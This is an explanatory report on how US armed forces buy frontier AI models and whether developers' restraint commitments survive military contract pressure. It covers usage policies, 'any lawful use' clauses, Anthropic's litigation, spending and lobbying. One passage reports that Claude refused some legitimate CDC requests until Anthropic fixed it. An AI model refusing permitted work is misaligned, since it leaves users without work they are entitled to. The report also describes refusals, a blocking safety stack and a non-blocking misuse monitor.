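# Military procurement of advanced AI and whether developers' restraint commitments hold

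## What do armed forces buy from AI companies, and what do the companies promise?

Armed forces now buy frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A handful of companies build them, mainly for businesses and the public: Anthropic makes Claude, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini and xAI makes Grok. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and by the summer of 2025 all four companies held defence contracts.

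AI companies have also made restraint commitments, which are public promises not to build, sell or permit something they otherwise could. For example, a company may promise that its model will not direct weapons, or that it will stop training a model that proves too dangerous. A military customer may want what a promise rules out, and it has legal powers that ordinary customers lack. Most of the public record of such conflicts comes from the United States, where lawsuits have forced the release of contracts and emails.

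### What the money buys

The customer in most of the known cases is the US Department of Defense, which since September 2025 also calls itself the Department of War; "the Pentagon" covers both names. Its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, the CDAO, exists to get AI into use across the armed forces and can award contracts by itself. In July 2025 the CDAO (2025) announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. (A ceiling is the most the Pentagon may pay, which can be far more than it spends.)

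The simplest thing armed forces buy from AI companies is access to their models. Since December 2025 the Pentagon has run GenAI.mil, a platform where its staff can use commercial models for unclassified work. It offered Gemini first and added adapted versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August 2026. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) reports more than 1.7 million users out of some 3 million personnel. They mostly use it for paperwork on planning, policy, logistics and administration. The example the Pentagon highlights is an order for a military exercise, which nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps finished in six weeks. The Pentagon estimates that a much larger staff would normally need six to nine months.

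Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes a less impressed official, who pays for Claude privately and does in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained that GenAI.mil does not connect to an inbox and that its users cannot build agents, programs in which a model carries out tasks by itself. This seems to conflict with Edwards (2026), *Cameron Stanley*, which two months earlier reported the CDAO chief's count of more than 100,000 custom agents on the platform. Perhaps the official and the chief meant different things by "agent".

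Companies also sell custom models. Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, which Anthropic reserves for national security users. Much of what the public knows about Claude Gov comes from *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in a lawsuit Anthropic brought against the Pentagon. Anthropic sued after it refused to drop two limits on military use and the Pentagon excluded it as a "supply chain risk", a supplier that endangers national security systems.

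Armed forces also get access to the companies' staff. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, an article in The Intercept, draws on more than 400 pages of documents about the July 2025 agreements, many of them heavily redacted, which reporters obtained by suing. All four companies had agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and where the technology is going, to run tabletop exercises with it, and to forecast the risks of their own products. In return, they could receive briefings on military missions and threats. A February 2026 amendment lets OpenAI post engineers to combatant commands, the headquarters that run American military operations. OpenAI presents these engineers as a safeguard because they could notice misuse. But Sophia Goodfriend, a Cambridge researcher interviewed by The Intercept, says the companies' close involvement in building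 military systems gives her reason to doubt the limits they say they have set.

The more sensitive work takes place on classified networks, which are separate computer systems for information that the government rates confidential, secret or top secret. The Pentagon grades its cloud systems by "impact level". Level 5 is for sensitive but unclassified material, such as that on GenAI.mil, and level 6 is for secret data. Level 7 is a semi-official term for a further tier (Breaking Defense, 2026). In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put their products on levels 6 and 7, for warfighting and intelligence as well as office work.

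### Who stands between the developer and the soldier

Some of the eight companies supply the infrastructure that models run on. Cloud providers Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle run the data centres, and Nvidia makes the chips. Before a new Claude model goes into military use, cloud providers and the Pentagon test it. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises the tests.

Integrators, which build military systems out of other firms' components and sell the whole, matter more for promises. The best known is Palantir, whose Maven Smart System combines military data for commanders and analysts. For a time, Claude was one of its components. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude, running inside Maven, was generating proposed targets during the American campaign in Iran in 2026. So a general-purpose model, the same kind of product that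 drafts exercise orders, was being used to support targeting through another company's software.

Developers sometimes know very little about how armed forces use their tools. When Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in a strike that killed 120 Iranian schoolchildren on the first day of the war, he said he did not know, according to The Intercept.

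The developer's legal position is weak as well. Tillipman explains that a developer that supplies its model through an integrator may have no direct say over how soldiers use it, because the terms governing that use may be in a commercial agreement between the two companies. The Pentagon's contract is with the integrator, which can switch to another model. Vincent reported that in September 2026 Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, told reporters that all the Maven work had moved off Claude "months ago". That March, the Washington Post had described commanders as so dependent on Claude that the administration would use its powers to keep the model if Anthropic tried to withdraw it. Both accounts can be true, because an embedded model is hard to remove within a week but replaceable within a year. Its developer therefore has less leverage than commanders' short-term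 dependence suggests.

### Two kinds of promise

A use limit is a promise about what customers may do with a model. OpenAI has three that it calls red lines: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. A development commitment is a promise about what the developer itself will do, such as pausing training when a model crosses a risk threshold.

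Military procurement puts pressure on use limits and on commitments to slow development in different ways. A military customer that dislikes a specific use limit can ask the company to remove it during negotiations. The possibility that a rival will win the contract is enough to push a company to train its next model sooner, even if the military never asks it to.

A company's limits on how its models may be used sometimes depend on its commitments about how it develops them. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) describes how the company relaxes its rules for selected government customers, for example to allow the analysis of foreign intelligence. Anthropic offers these exceptions only for models at "AI Safety Level 2", a grade from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous.

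### Four places where a promise can sit

The same sentence, "our model will not be used to direct weapons", is worth more or less depending on where a company puts it.

| Where the promise sits | Who can change it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Published principle | The company alone | As a rule nobody, by legal means; staff, customers and the press can make a reversal costly |
| Usage policy | The company alone, though a large customer can bargain for its own version | The company, by cutting off access, where it can see the use |
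| Contract clause | Both parties, though the government has some powers to act alone | Either party, usually after the event |
| Technical safeguard | Whoever controls the model and the software around it | Nobody has to; the safeguard acts at the moment of use |

In the national security principles it published in July 2026, OpenAI repeats the three red lines and says its contracts contain them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Readers cannot check this without seeing the contracts. Public opinion can still have an effect. When OpenAI announced its classified-network deal in February 2026, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, and some users began a boycott. Within days OpenAI had published stronger wording on surveillance, which Tillipman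 attributes to the backlash rather than to any legal review.

A usage policy lists the uses a developer permits and forbids. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* bars customers from using Claude for weapons development, targeting or battlefield management, and the company may warn, slow down or cut off customers it suspects of breaking the rules. Anthropic also says that it will update the policy as risks change and that it may agree to different terms with governments, which it has done. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that by January 2026 the version for the Pentagon's platform partners permitted offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, though it had always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic's public page about exceptions, dated March 2026, lists "malicious cyber operations" among the uses that stay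 forbidden. Someone who read only that page would have thought the military terms were stricter than they were, unless "malicious" excludes whatever a friendly military does.

Small differences in a policy's wording can matter a good deal. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* points out that OpenAI's policy restricted "unauthorized monitoring" of individuals, which may leave room for any monitoring the law authorises.

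Contract clauses look firmer because neither side can normally rewrite them alone, but the US government can end a contract for its own convenience and, under the usual procurement rules, direct changes to it. A contractor who objects must typically keep working and claim money later. Many AI deals seem to be other transaction agreements, flexible contracts outside most of those rules, under which a company has only the remedies it negotiated. Tillipman concludes that a contractor's protection tends to arrive months or years after the disputed use. The Pentagon also now wants an "any lawful use" clause in its AI contracts, which lets it use a model for anything the law permits, even if the supplier's usage policy forbids it. Because the government is the first to interpret the law, such a clause lets it decide borderline cases instead of the supplier.

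In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the department breaks the terms. Termination prevents later misuse but comes too late for the misuse that prompted it, and if the Washington Post's account of Claude is right, the government might not let a supplier leave.

The last kind of promise, technical safeguards, is the only one that can stop a forbidden use while someone is attempting it. Developers train models to decline certain requests, which the industry calls refusals. They also put safeguards in the software around the model, such as programs that detect and block forbidden requests. OpenAI calls its own set a safety stack. It says that it runs this stack itself and supplies its models to the Pentagon only through the cloud, and that it can therefore check for itself whether anyone crosses its red lines. Anthropic had much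 less control. Claude Gov had a monitor that gave risk scores to users' requests, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California therefore called the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the requests, or alter a model or shut it down after delivery.

A month later, a different court took another view of the company's technical power. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three judges upheld a separate order that excluded Claude from Pentagon systems. They reasoned that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The two findings conflict less than they seem to,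 because training comes before delivery. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests before handing it over, and those refusals then work on any network without further help. After delivery, the developer cannot add new refusals or find out whether users have prompted the model into complying.

Models also sometimes refuse legitimate requests. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix the problem. Such experiences may lead customers to regard refusals in general as a defect. One Pentagon document describes custom OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates", according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI says that the document was a draft and that the company rejected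 the phrase, and the Pentagon says that no active contract contains it. Even a draft is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted. Tillipman asks whether the safety stack or the contract prevails when the stack blocks a use that an "any lawful use" clause permits, and nobody has settled that question in public.

### When does a promise hold?

A restraint commitment holds if the developer still observes it after being given a good reason not to, and if what it was meant to prevent does not happen. Keeping the commitment on a website is not enough. By this standard, a commitment can end up in one of five conditions.

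- Kept at a cost. The developer refused to give way and lost money, contracts or official favour for it.
- Kept untested. The promise stands, but nobody with anything to offer has asked the developer to break it. OpenAI's ban on "social credit" scoring belongs here for as long as no military customer wants such a system.
- Narrowed. The developer still has a limit, but it covers less than before.
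- Withdrawn. The developer dropped the promise, as OpenAI did in 2024 with a ban on "military and warfare" uses.
- Formally kept while the use it was meant to prevent goes ahead. A ban on "intentional" surveillance would end this way if a model turned out files on citizens as a by-product of some other task.

One episode can produce more than one of these outcomes. Anthropic narrowed its military policy in talks with the Pentagon by giving up most of its restrictions, but it kept the last two even though refusing to drop them hurt the company.

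Untested promises are probably the most numerous, and they are weak evidence that a company will show restraint. A promise is tested only when a customer wants what it forbids, the model is good enough to supply it, and the company would lose something by refusing. A promise not to let a model fly drones takes no restraint to keep while the model cannot fly them. The tests that become public are also unrepresentative, since a dispute usually reaches the newspapers because the talks went badly. If a company quietly gave way in a classified contract, its public record would look the same as that of a company that was never asked.

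## How does military procurement create lasting demand for advanced AI?

As far as public records show, the Pentagon has committed little money under the agreements it announced with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025. The agreements matter because the law they were made under lets the Pentagon follow a successful trial with a long-term purchase without holding a new competition. OpenAI's agreement, the best documented of the four, shows how this works.

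### From trial to standing purchase

All four are other transaction agreements. Congress first allowed these in 1989, as a pilot programme to draw universities and other newcomers into military work (Toh and Ayoub, *The Business of Military AI*, Brennan Center for Justice, 2026). Spending through them rose from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, and most of the money has gone to the big established contractors.

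The current law is section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*. It defines prototypes loosely, to include new business processes and pilots that apply commercial technology to a defence purpose, so the Pentagon can treat a trial of ChatGPT on health-care paperwork as a prototype. If officials expect a project to cost between $100 million and $500 million, the head of the contracting office must find in writing that this kind of agreement is essential to the project's success. Officials must notify Congress beforehand only if they expect the cost to exceed $500 million.

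HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590012*, an entry in a database of federal contracts, records an open competition and a start date of 16 June 2025 for OpenAI's agreement. The Pentagon valued the agreement at $200 million but obligated, or legally committed to pay, only $1,999,998 at signing. HigherGov lists the same obligated amount for Anthropic.

Under the contract papers that The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon could give the companies datasets for testing models on military tasks, along with its plans for adopting AI, and the companies would comment on those plans. Google also agreed to brief officials on how adversaries use AI. The suppliers therefore help decide what the Pentagon needs. The Pentagon also asks the companies to forecast AI risks. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, sees a conflict of interest in this.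 She says the companies' forecasts so far offer little evidence and dwell on dangers that suit them, such as an arms race. The Pentagon still has a fair reason to ask, since the developers know earlier than anyone else what their next models will do.

These agreements grow through amendments. Later versions list extra deliverables, which the government has blacked out. By 31 March 2026 the Pentagon had extended OpenAI's agreement from June 2026 to June 2027 and raised its value in the database by one dollar, to $1,999,999. OpenAI has probably earned more than that from the military, because the database may omit classified work and other commands make their own deals. HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HB00012690001* shows that US Cyber Command committed $3.5 million to OpenAI in October 2025 for "AI platform training". The largest known change of scope came in February 2026, when OpenAI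 agreed to supply classified networks. Google and xAI soon did the same, while Anthropic refused to sign without its two limits.

Under section 4022(f), if the Pentagon picked a company competitively and the company completed its prototype, officials may give it a production contract with no further competition, even if the original call for proposals never mentioned one. (The Pentagon's own contracting rule, *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts*, is stricter and requires proof that the call did provide for production.) A company that missed the 2025 competition may therefore never get to bid for the larger production contract. The Pentagon itself decides whether a prototype succeeded. For a production award above $100 million, a senior official must find in writing that the award is essential to critical national security objectives, and must tell Congress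 at the time. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, is one of the officials who can sign that finding.

In March 2026 HigherGov still listed OpenAI's agreement as a prototype, but such trials can grow into lasting programs. Project Maven began in 2017 as a pilot for sorting through drone footage. It is now a "program of record", which means it has its own long-term funding in the defence budget. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Pentagon plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, almost three times what it first budgeted.

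The Army's augmented-reality headset went much worse. Microsoft won an agreement worth up to $22 billion. The programme had cost about $1.5 billion by 2023, and most soldiers who tried the headset reported at least one physical impairment. The Army still kept the programme and transferred it to Anduril, a younger defence company, in 2025, so military demand for a technology can evidently continue after both a product and its supplier fail.

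### What the January 2026 memo rewards

Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth made frontier models central to military planning in an AI strategy memo on 9 January 2026. The memo set out to make the military an "AI-first" force and launched seven projects, including GenAI.mil and Agent Network (Department of War, 2026). Agent Network develops AI agents for work ranging from campaign planning to the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Every service, command and defence agency had 30 days to name at least three more projects, which the CDAO ranks by speed and impact.

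Hegseth also ordered the CDAO to get the latest models to military users within 30 days of their public release and to make this "a primary procurement criterion". A developer can still delay a model's public release for safety tests without missing this deadline, though its older model may compare poorly with a rival's new one. The deadline puts more pressure on a developer that has already released a model to the public and wants two more months to study how it behaves in military settings.

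So far the Pentagon has fallen well short of its own deadline. MeriTalk's *DOD Adds ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* reports that the Pentagon announced ChatGPT's arrival on 9 February 2026, but staff did not get it until 31 August. Slow security approval is one likely reason. Software needs an "authority to operate" before it can run on a military network, and Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (2026), a Naval Postgraduate School symposium paper, finds that the Army, Navy and Air Force routinely take three to six months or longer to grant one.

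Hegseth's remedy is a monthly "Barrier Removal Board", which can waive any requirement that Congress has not written into law. His list of possible barriers includes testing and certification. Courtney points out that the board deals with obstacles case by case, after they arise. The board cannot waive the rules that Congress passed in December 2025, which require a security policy for military AI and a common framework for assessing models. That framework is not due until June 2027, well after the order to move quickly.

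The CDAO is to measure how much people use each AI system and how it affects their missions, and these measures will largely determine which systems get more funding and which the Pentagon retires. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a budget review. Under this scheme, a tool should do well if soldiers find it helpful, but also if their superiors keep telling them to use it. The headline of Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, includes an example of such encouragement, "Use GenAI.mil, do the best you can".

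Hegseth's instruction on contract terms bears most directly on restraint commitments. He wanted models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave procurement officials 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon agreement in June 2025, it had said that all uses must be consistent with its usage policies.

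Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* advises contractors that, under the memo, awards may come to depend on how often they update their models, how well those models perform, and how willing the companies are to support unconstrained lawful uses. The firm expects tension with commercial safety guardrails and suggests some companies may have to consider separate commercial and military products.

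Hegseth defended the haste by saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means getting an AI system to do what people intend. He gave no estimate of either risk, and which is greater surely depends on the task. A poorly aligned model would only waste some time if it drafted award citations, but it could get the wrong people killed if it ranked targets. Courtney proposes automated approval in 72 hours for chatbots and document summaries, a 15-day review for tools such as intelligence aids, and full testing for targeting and weapons. That would keep most of the speed Hegseth wants, because most of what GenAI.mil's users do is office work.

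### How much money is involved?

Published figures for military AI run from $2 million to more than $90 billion because they measure different things. Some are contract ceilings, and others are the president's budget requests to Congress. Obligations come closest to money spent, though payment may follow later. Medill on the Hill's *Data and decisions* (2026) gives one of the few requests specifically for AI. *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (Denford, Dawson and Desouza, 2026) gives the broadest count of contracts, based on a search of federal contract descriptions for "artificial intelligence" or "AI".

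| Amount | Kind of figure | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | Request, fiscal 2025 | Pentagon AI programmes | Medill on the Hill |
| $13.4 billion | Request, fiscal 2026 | Autonomous systems, including drones | Toh and Ayoub |
| $91.8 billion | Ceilings, September 2023 to March 2026 | Federal contracts that mention AI | Denford and colleagues |
| $7.2 billion | Obligations, same period | The same contracts | Denford and colleagues |
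| $200 million | Ceiling | OpenAI's prototype agreement | HigherGov |
| $2 million | Obligations by 31 March 2026 | The same agreement | HigherGov |

The fiscal 2026 figure covers aircraft and boats as well as the software that steers them, and it excludes AI for offices, maintenance and much intelligence work. The two requests therefore do not show a sevenfold rise in one year.

The contract count shows rapid growth. Obligations rose tenfold from $675 million in the previous count, which covered January 2022 to September 2023. Part of the increase comes from the longer period, and part may come from contractors using the term "AI" more often, but neither is likely to account for a tenfold rise. The Pentagon accounts for 98.9% of the contracts' potential value. The government had obligated less than 8% of that value by March 2026, so most of the $91.8 billion is spending that the contracts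 allow but the government has not yet committed to.

Congress has also supplied money outside the annual budget. Hegseth's memo draws on the 2025 reconciliation act, the tax and spending law that President Trump calls the One Big Beautiful Bill. Congress has appropriated another $25 billion for Golden Dome, a planned missile shield that will rely partly on AI, though most of the cost is presumably not software.

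For fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, Trump requested $1.5 trillion in total for defence, up from about $1 trillion the year before. Congress has not agreed. Defense Daily reports that the attempt to fund the increase through another reconciliation bill seems to have failed, and that the White House has asked for the next stopgap funding bill to include exemptions for munitions, a new battleship and Golden Dome. The Pentagon's AI plans therefore depend on a budget it may not get.

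### Why the demand persists

Early in 2025, about 80,000 people at the Pentagon used generative AI, mostly through models that military laboratories had built. The number had reached 1.5 million by May 2026, according to Smith (2026) in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*. In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer gave a figure higher than the usual 1.7 million, as Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*.

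A better sign of habit is the estimate in Harper (2026), *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, that some 500,000 people, about a sixth of the workforce, use the platform nearly every day. These are the people who would object if it were withdrawn. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, however, describes mixed reviews, with praise for its help with memos and slides but doubts about its accuracy and whether it has any military use beyond those tasks. One defence official called the platform "a collection of stovepiped commercial products that you lock yourself into".

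AI companies have encouraged this habit with low prices. In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced a deal offering ChatGPT for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). Within days, Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of government for $1, according to another GSA announcement (2025). By September 2026 the GSA had replaced the $1 ChatGPT deal with discounted prices based on usage. Software companies often charge very little at first and more once people depend on the product. These deals were for the government in general, but they affect military staff in the same way.

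Security approvals also favour existing suppliers. A newcomer may wait six months for permission to run on one network, and Courtney notes that approval for the Army's office network does not carry over to its systems in the field. Edwards reports that the Pentagon is testing AI agents that do some of the compliance paperwork, which could make entry easier. Demand is also spreading to new networks, because officials plan to put frontier models on secret and top secret systems and into "special access programs", which have even tighter controls.

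Demand also lasts because a product is hard to remove once other systems depend on it. When Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology in February 2026, he gave them six months to prevent disruption, according to Fortune (2026). Courtney warns that the military also pays more when its contracts don't secure enough rights to data and software, because only the original supplier can then do the work.

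To remedy this, Hegseth's memo also requires "modular" systems, with connections documented well enough for another company to replace a part without the main contractor's help. If that works, it will make each model easier to replace without reducing the demand for models. The Pentagon took Claude out of Maven but kept Maven. The military seems more locked in to the platform, which has the data and the users, than to any one model. In 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir into a single agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. Toh and Ayoub add that some of Palantir's start-up competitors rely on it for key components, so Palantir can profit even from contracts it loses.

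A shortage of computing power could hold demand back. Cameron Stanley, the head of the CDAO, said in September 2026 that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity", according to Harper. He wants models of the right size for each job, which would reduce running costs. That goal fits poorly with an order to give everyone the newest model within 30 days.

### Rivalry and lobbying

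Hegseth's memo describes military AI as a race that will last "for the foreseeable future" but names no rival country. Others who describe such a race usually mean China. Courtney traces the American programme to China's national AI plan of 2017 and to a US commission that warned in 2021 that the United States was not ready to compete. The rivalry is real, but it can justify buying AI indefinitely, since the United States would have to catch up if it were behind and protect its lead if it were ahead. Officials cannot use it to decide how much AI is enough or whether a particular model helps.

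Companies that sell to the military make the same argument. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, has said that the West has "empirically lost deterrence" against China because of excessive regulation and bureaucracy. In 2025, the Army commissioned Sankar and three other technology executives, including one from OpenAI, as reserve lieutenant colonels to advise it on AI. The Army says the executives will have no part in its contracts with companies. Toh and Ayoub reply that the executives' advice could still increase the use of their employers' products.

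AI-focused defence companies are quickly increasing their spending on lobbying, though they still spend far less than traditional contractors. Defense Daily reports that OpenSecrets, a non-profit that tracks money in politics, found that dozens of these companies spent more than $10 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026. Their spending had risen by more than 60% in a year, while traditional contractors' spending had flattened. According to *OpenAI, Anthropic surge to record lobbying spending ahead of midterms*, the eight largest traditional contractors spent $19.68 million in the second quarter alone.

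The frontier developers also lobby, though mostly on other matters. Anthropic spent more than $3.5 million on lobbying in the first half of 2026, more than in all of 2025, and listed Pentagon procurement among its subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic is also suing the Pentagon, but it can still lobby for better terms.

This does not prove that lobbying wins contracts. In Military Times' *Defense contractors have donated millions to members of Congress, new report finds* (2026), Greg Williams of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, says the link between campaign donations and contracts is not that straightforward. He points instead to a push for faster purchasing with less oversight. The Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Armed Services Committee, who co-sponsored a bill to speed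 up procurement, each received $7,000 from a co-founder of Anduril. These sums are tiny compared with a defence budget, and both men may have favoured the bill anyway. But easier rules would help every company in the market, including those that made no donations.

### Does the military drive commercial AI or follow it?

Even so, the Pentagon's own documents give reason to doubt that its demand matters much to the development of AI. Its 2022 strategy, which Courtney quotes, promised that it would be a "fast-follower" where market forces drive the technology, and the CDAO described the July 2025 agreements as part of a "commercial-first approach". Hegseth's 30-day rule applies to models that the public already has. He also hopes to benefit from the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI, which suggests that he does not expect the Pentagon to fund the technology's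 development itself.

Denford and colleagues cite a projection of $2.52 trillion for worldwide AI spending in 2026, and the $7.2 billion that the US government obligated over two and a half years is only about 0.3% of that. Toh and Ayoub recall that military research money once helped create the techniques behind Google search and Apple's Siri, but at the time private investors were not competing to fund the same work.

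The sceptical view fits frontier models well but military AI more broadly much less well. Anduril, which sells AI-guided drones and surveillance systems, grew its annual defence revenue from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, and a civilian market for armed drones is hard to imagine. Military systems are also beginning to use frontier models. In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a $100 million contest for software that directs drone swarms on a commander's orders, and one successful team plans to use an OpenAI model to turn spoken commands into instructions for machines. A military customer created this use for the model, although OpenAI did not need military money to build it.

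Defence purchasing therefore explains little about why companies race to train larger models, but much more about what they adapt the models to do and which limits they have to negotiate away. It may also affect the pace of development through politics. When calls for a slowdown grew louder in September 2026, the Pentagon's top AI officer answered that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach", Graham reports. Even if the Pentagon paid little for frontier models, it has made them available to more than half its staff, so it has its own reasons to oppose a pause.

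## Why would an AI company accept or refuse a military customer's terms?

The direct income from a Pentagon contract is too small to explain much of a frontier developer's decision. Each of the July 2025 agreements has a ceiling of $200 million over two years, or at most $25 million a quarter. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $17 billion a year later, according to a securities filing reported in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The most the Pentagon could have paid in a quarter therefore fell from about 1.8% of Anthropic's revenue to about 0.15%. The same amount was about 0.4% of OpenAI's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, which was $6.7 billion according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter*.

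The Pentagon committed about $2 million to Anthropic at signing, equal to some 16 minutes of the company's current revenue. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, about 250 customers each brought the company at least $10 million over twelve months. The Pentagon would be one of them if it spent up to its ceiling, but at $2 million it would rank with some 1,900 others. Anthropic puts all its government agency contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, though that figure may leave out military use through Palantir or a cloud provider.

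### What else can a company lose by refusing?

A developer blacklisted by the Pentagon may also lose commercial customers, because some of them sell to the Pentagon. When the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, it told both the armed forces and defence contractors to stop using the company's products, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*. An aircraft maker that uses Claude for its payroll software might drop it to be safe.

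Anthropic has told investors that the dispute could lead customers to delay or forgo purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That is weak evidence of actual losses, because companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus. Anthropic's revenue grew by about 144% in the quarter after the blacklisting, so it must have gained far more business than it lost, though it might have grown faster without the dispute.

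Economists usually explain a dominant buyer's power over its suppliers with the theory of monopsony, a market with only one buyer, which Joan Robinson analysed in *The Economics of Imperfect Competition* (1933). Because the sellers have nobody else to sell to, the buyer can force the price down by purchasing less. The same reasoning applies to other terms, such as use limits. The theory fits the makers of fighter aircraft well and a drone company such as Anduril fairly well, but it fits Anthropic and OpenAI badly because nearly all their revenue comes from other customers. If buying were the Pentagon's only power, either company could refuse its terms at hardly any cost.

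But the Pentagon is part of a government with many other powers. In June 2026 the Commerce Department put worldwide export restrictions on two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying. Mint reports that the department later lifted the restrictions. They may have been unrelated to the Pentagon dispute, but an executive considering refusing the Pentagon still has to think about what other departments could do. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, told Fortune (2026) that anyone betting on these companies should have expected government intervention.

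Investors give a company more to lose from a dispute with the government. Anthropic plans to sell shares to the public at a price that could value it at $2 trillion. If a dispute lowered that value by 1%, a figure used here only as an illustration, shareholders would lose $20 billion, or 100 times the $200 million contract ceiling. SpaceX, which signed one of the Pentagon's classified-network agreements in May 2026, told investors that good relations with government agencies were critical to its business.

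A small contract may also lead to a large one. *Pentagon strikes deals with 7 Big Tech companies after shunning Anthropic*, by Valinsky, describes technology companies competing for the AI money in the 2025 reconciliation act. William Rogerson's *Profit Regulation of Defense Contractors and Prizes for Innovation* (1989) describes this kind of incentive, arguing that the government lets contractors earn generous profits on production contracts and that the prospect of this "prize" induces them to spend their own money on research beforehand. The Pentagon's prototype agreements look very much like a way to qualify for such a prize. However, Rogerson's contractors developed weapons that they could sell to few other buyers. Frontier developers would do most of their research anyway, so the prize gives them more reason to accept military terms than to innovate.

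Sincere belief also matters. OpenAI says that "the people defending the United States should have the best tools in the world", according to an Associated Press story carried by Newsmax. Google told its staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Such statements are hard to test, since a company that only wanted the money would say the same.

Anthropic's case suggests that a company may want soldiers to have its model and still object to particular terms. The company says it is committed to working with free societies against the danger of high-tech surveillance states. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*, Amodei does not oppose fully autonomous weapons in principle, but he says current models are too unreliable for them.

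### Employees

Google's staff have once pressured the company into letting a Pentagon contract lapse. In 2018, more than 4,000 of them signed a petition against its work on drone footage, and several resigned, as *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) recounts.

In 2026 Google employees tried again, this time with employees of OpenAI. Nearly 900 people at the two companies signed a letter urging their leaders to refuse to provide the government with AI for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous lethal targeting (Nolan, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, 2026). In April more than 600 Google employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, asked their chief executive to reject a deal for classified networks (AFP, *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract*, 2026). That letter eventually gathered about 1,000 names, a researcher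 at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, told Nolan, but Google signed the deal. According to Eastern Eye's *Google is the third tech giant to sign a Pentagon deal*, 950 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to follow Anthropic's example, which sounds more like the earlier joint letter.

Some employees did more than sign a letter. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its Pentagon agreement and said that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got". More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. A company can ignore a thousand signatures more easily than the loss of a few dozen senior researchers, whom competitors would hire. But there have been few public resignations so far.

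Current and former employees gave Nolan several reasons why the 2018 method failed this time. Layoffs across the industry have made people more careful about their jobs. Google closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network after 2018, which made it harder to organise. Many staff had never heard of the 2026 deal because the company did not tell them it was negotiating one. Google could also point out that its competitors had already accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic had suffered for refusing.

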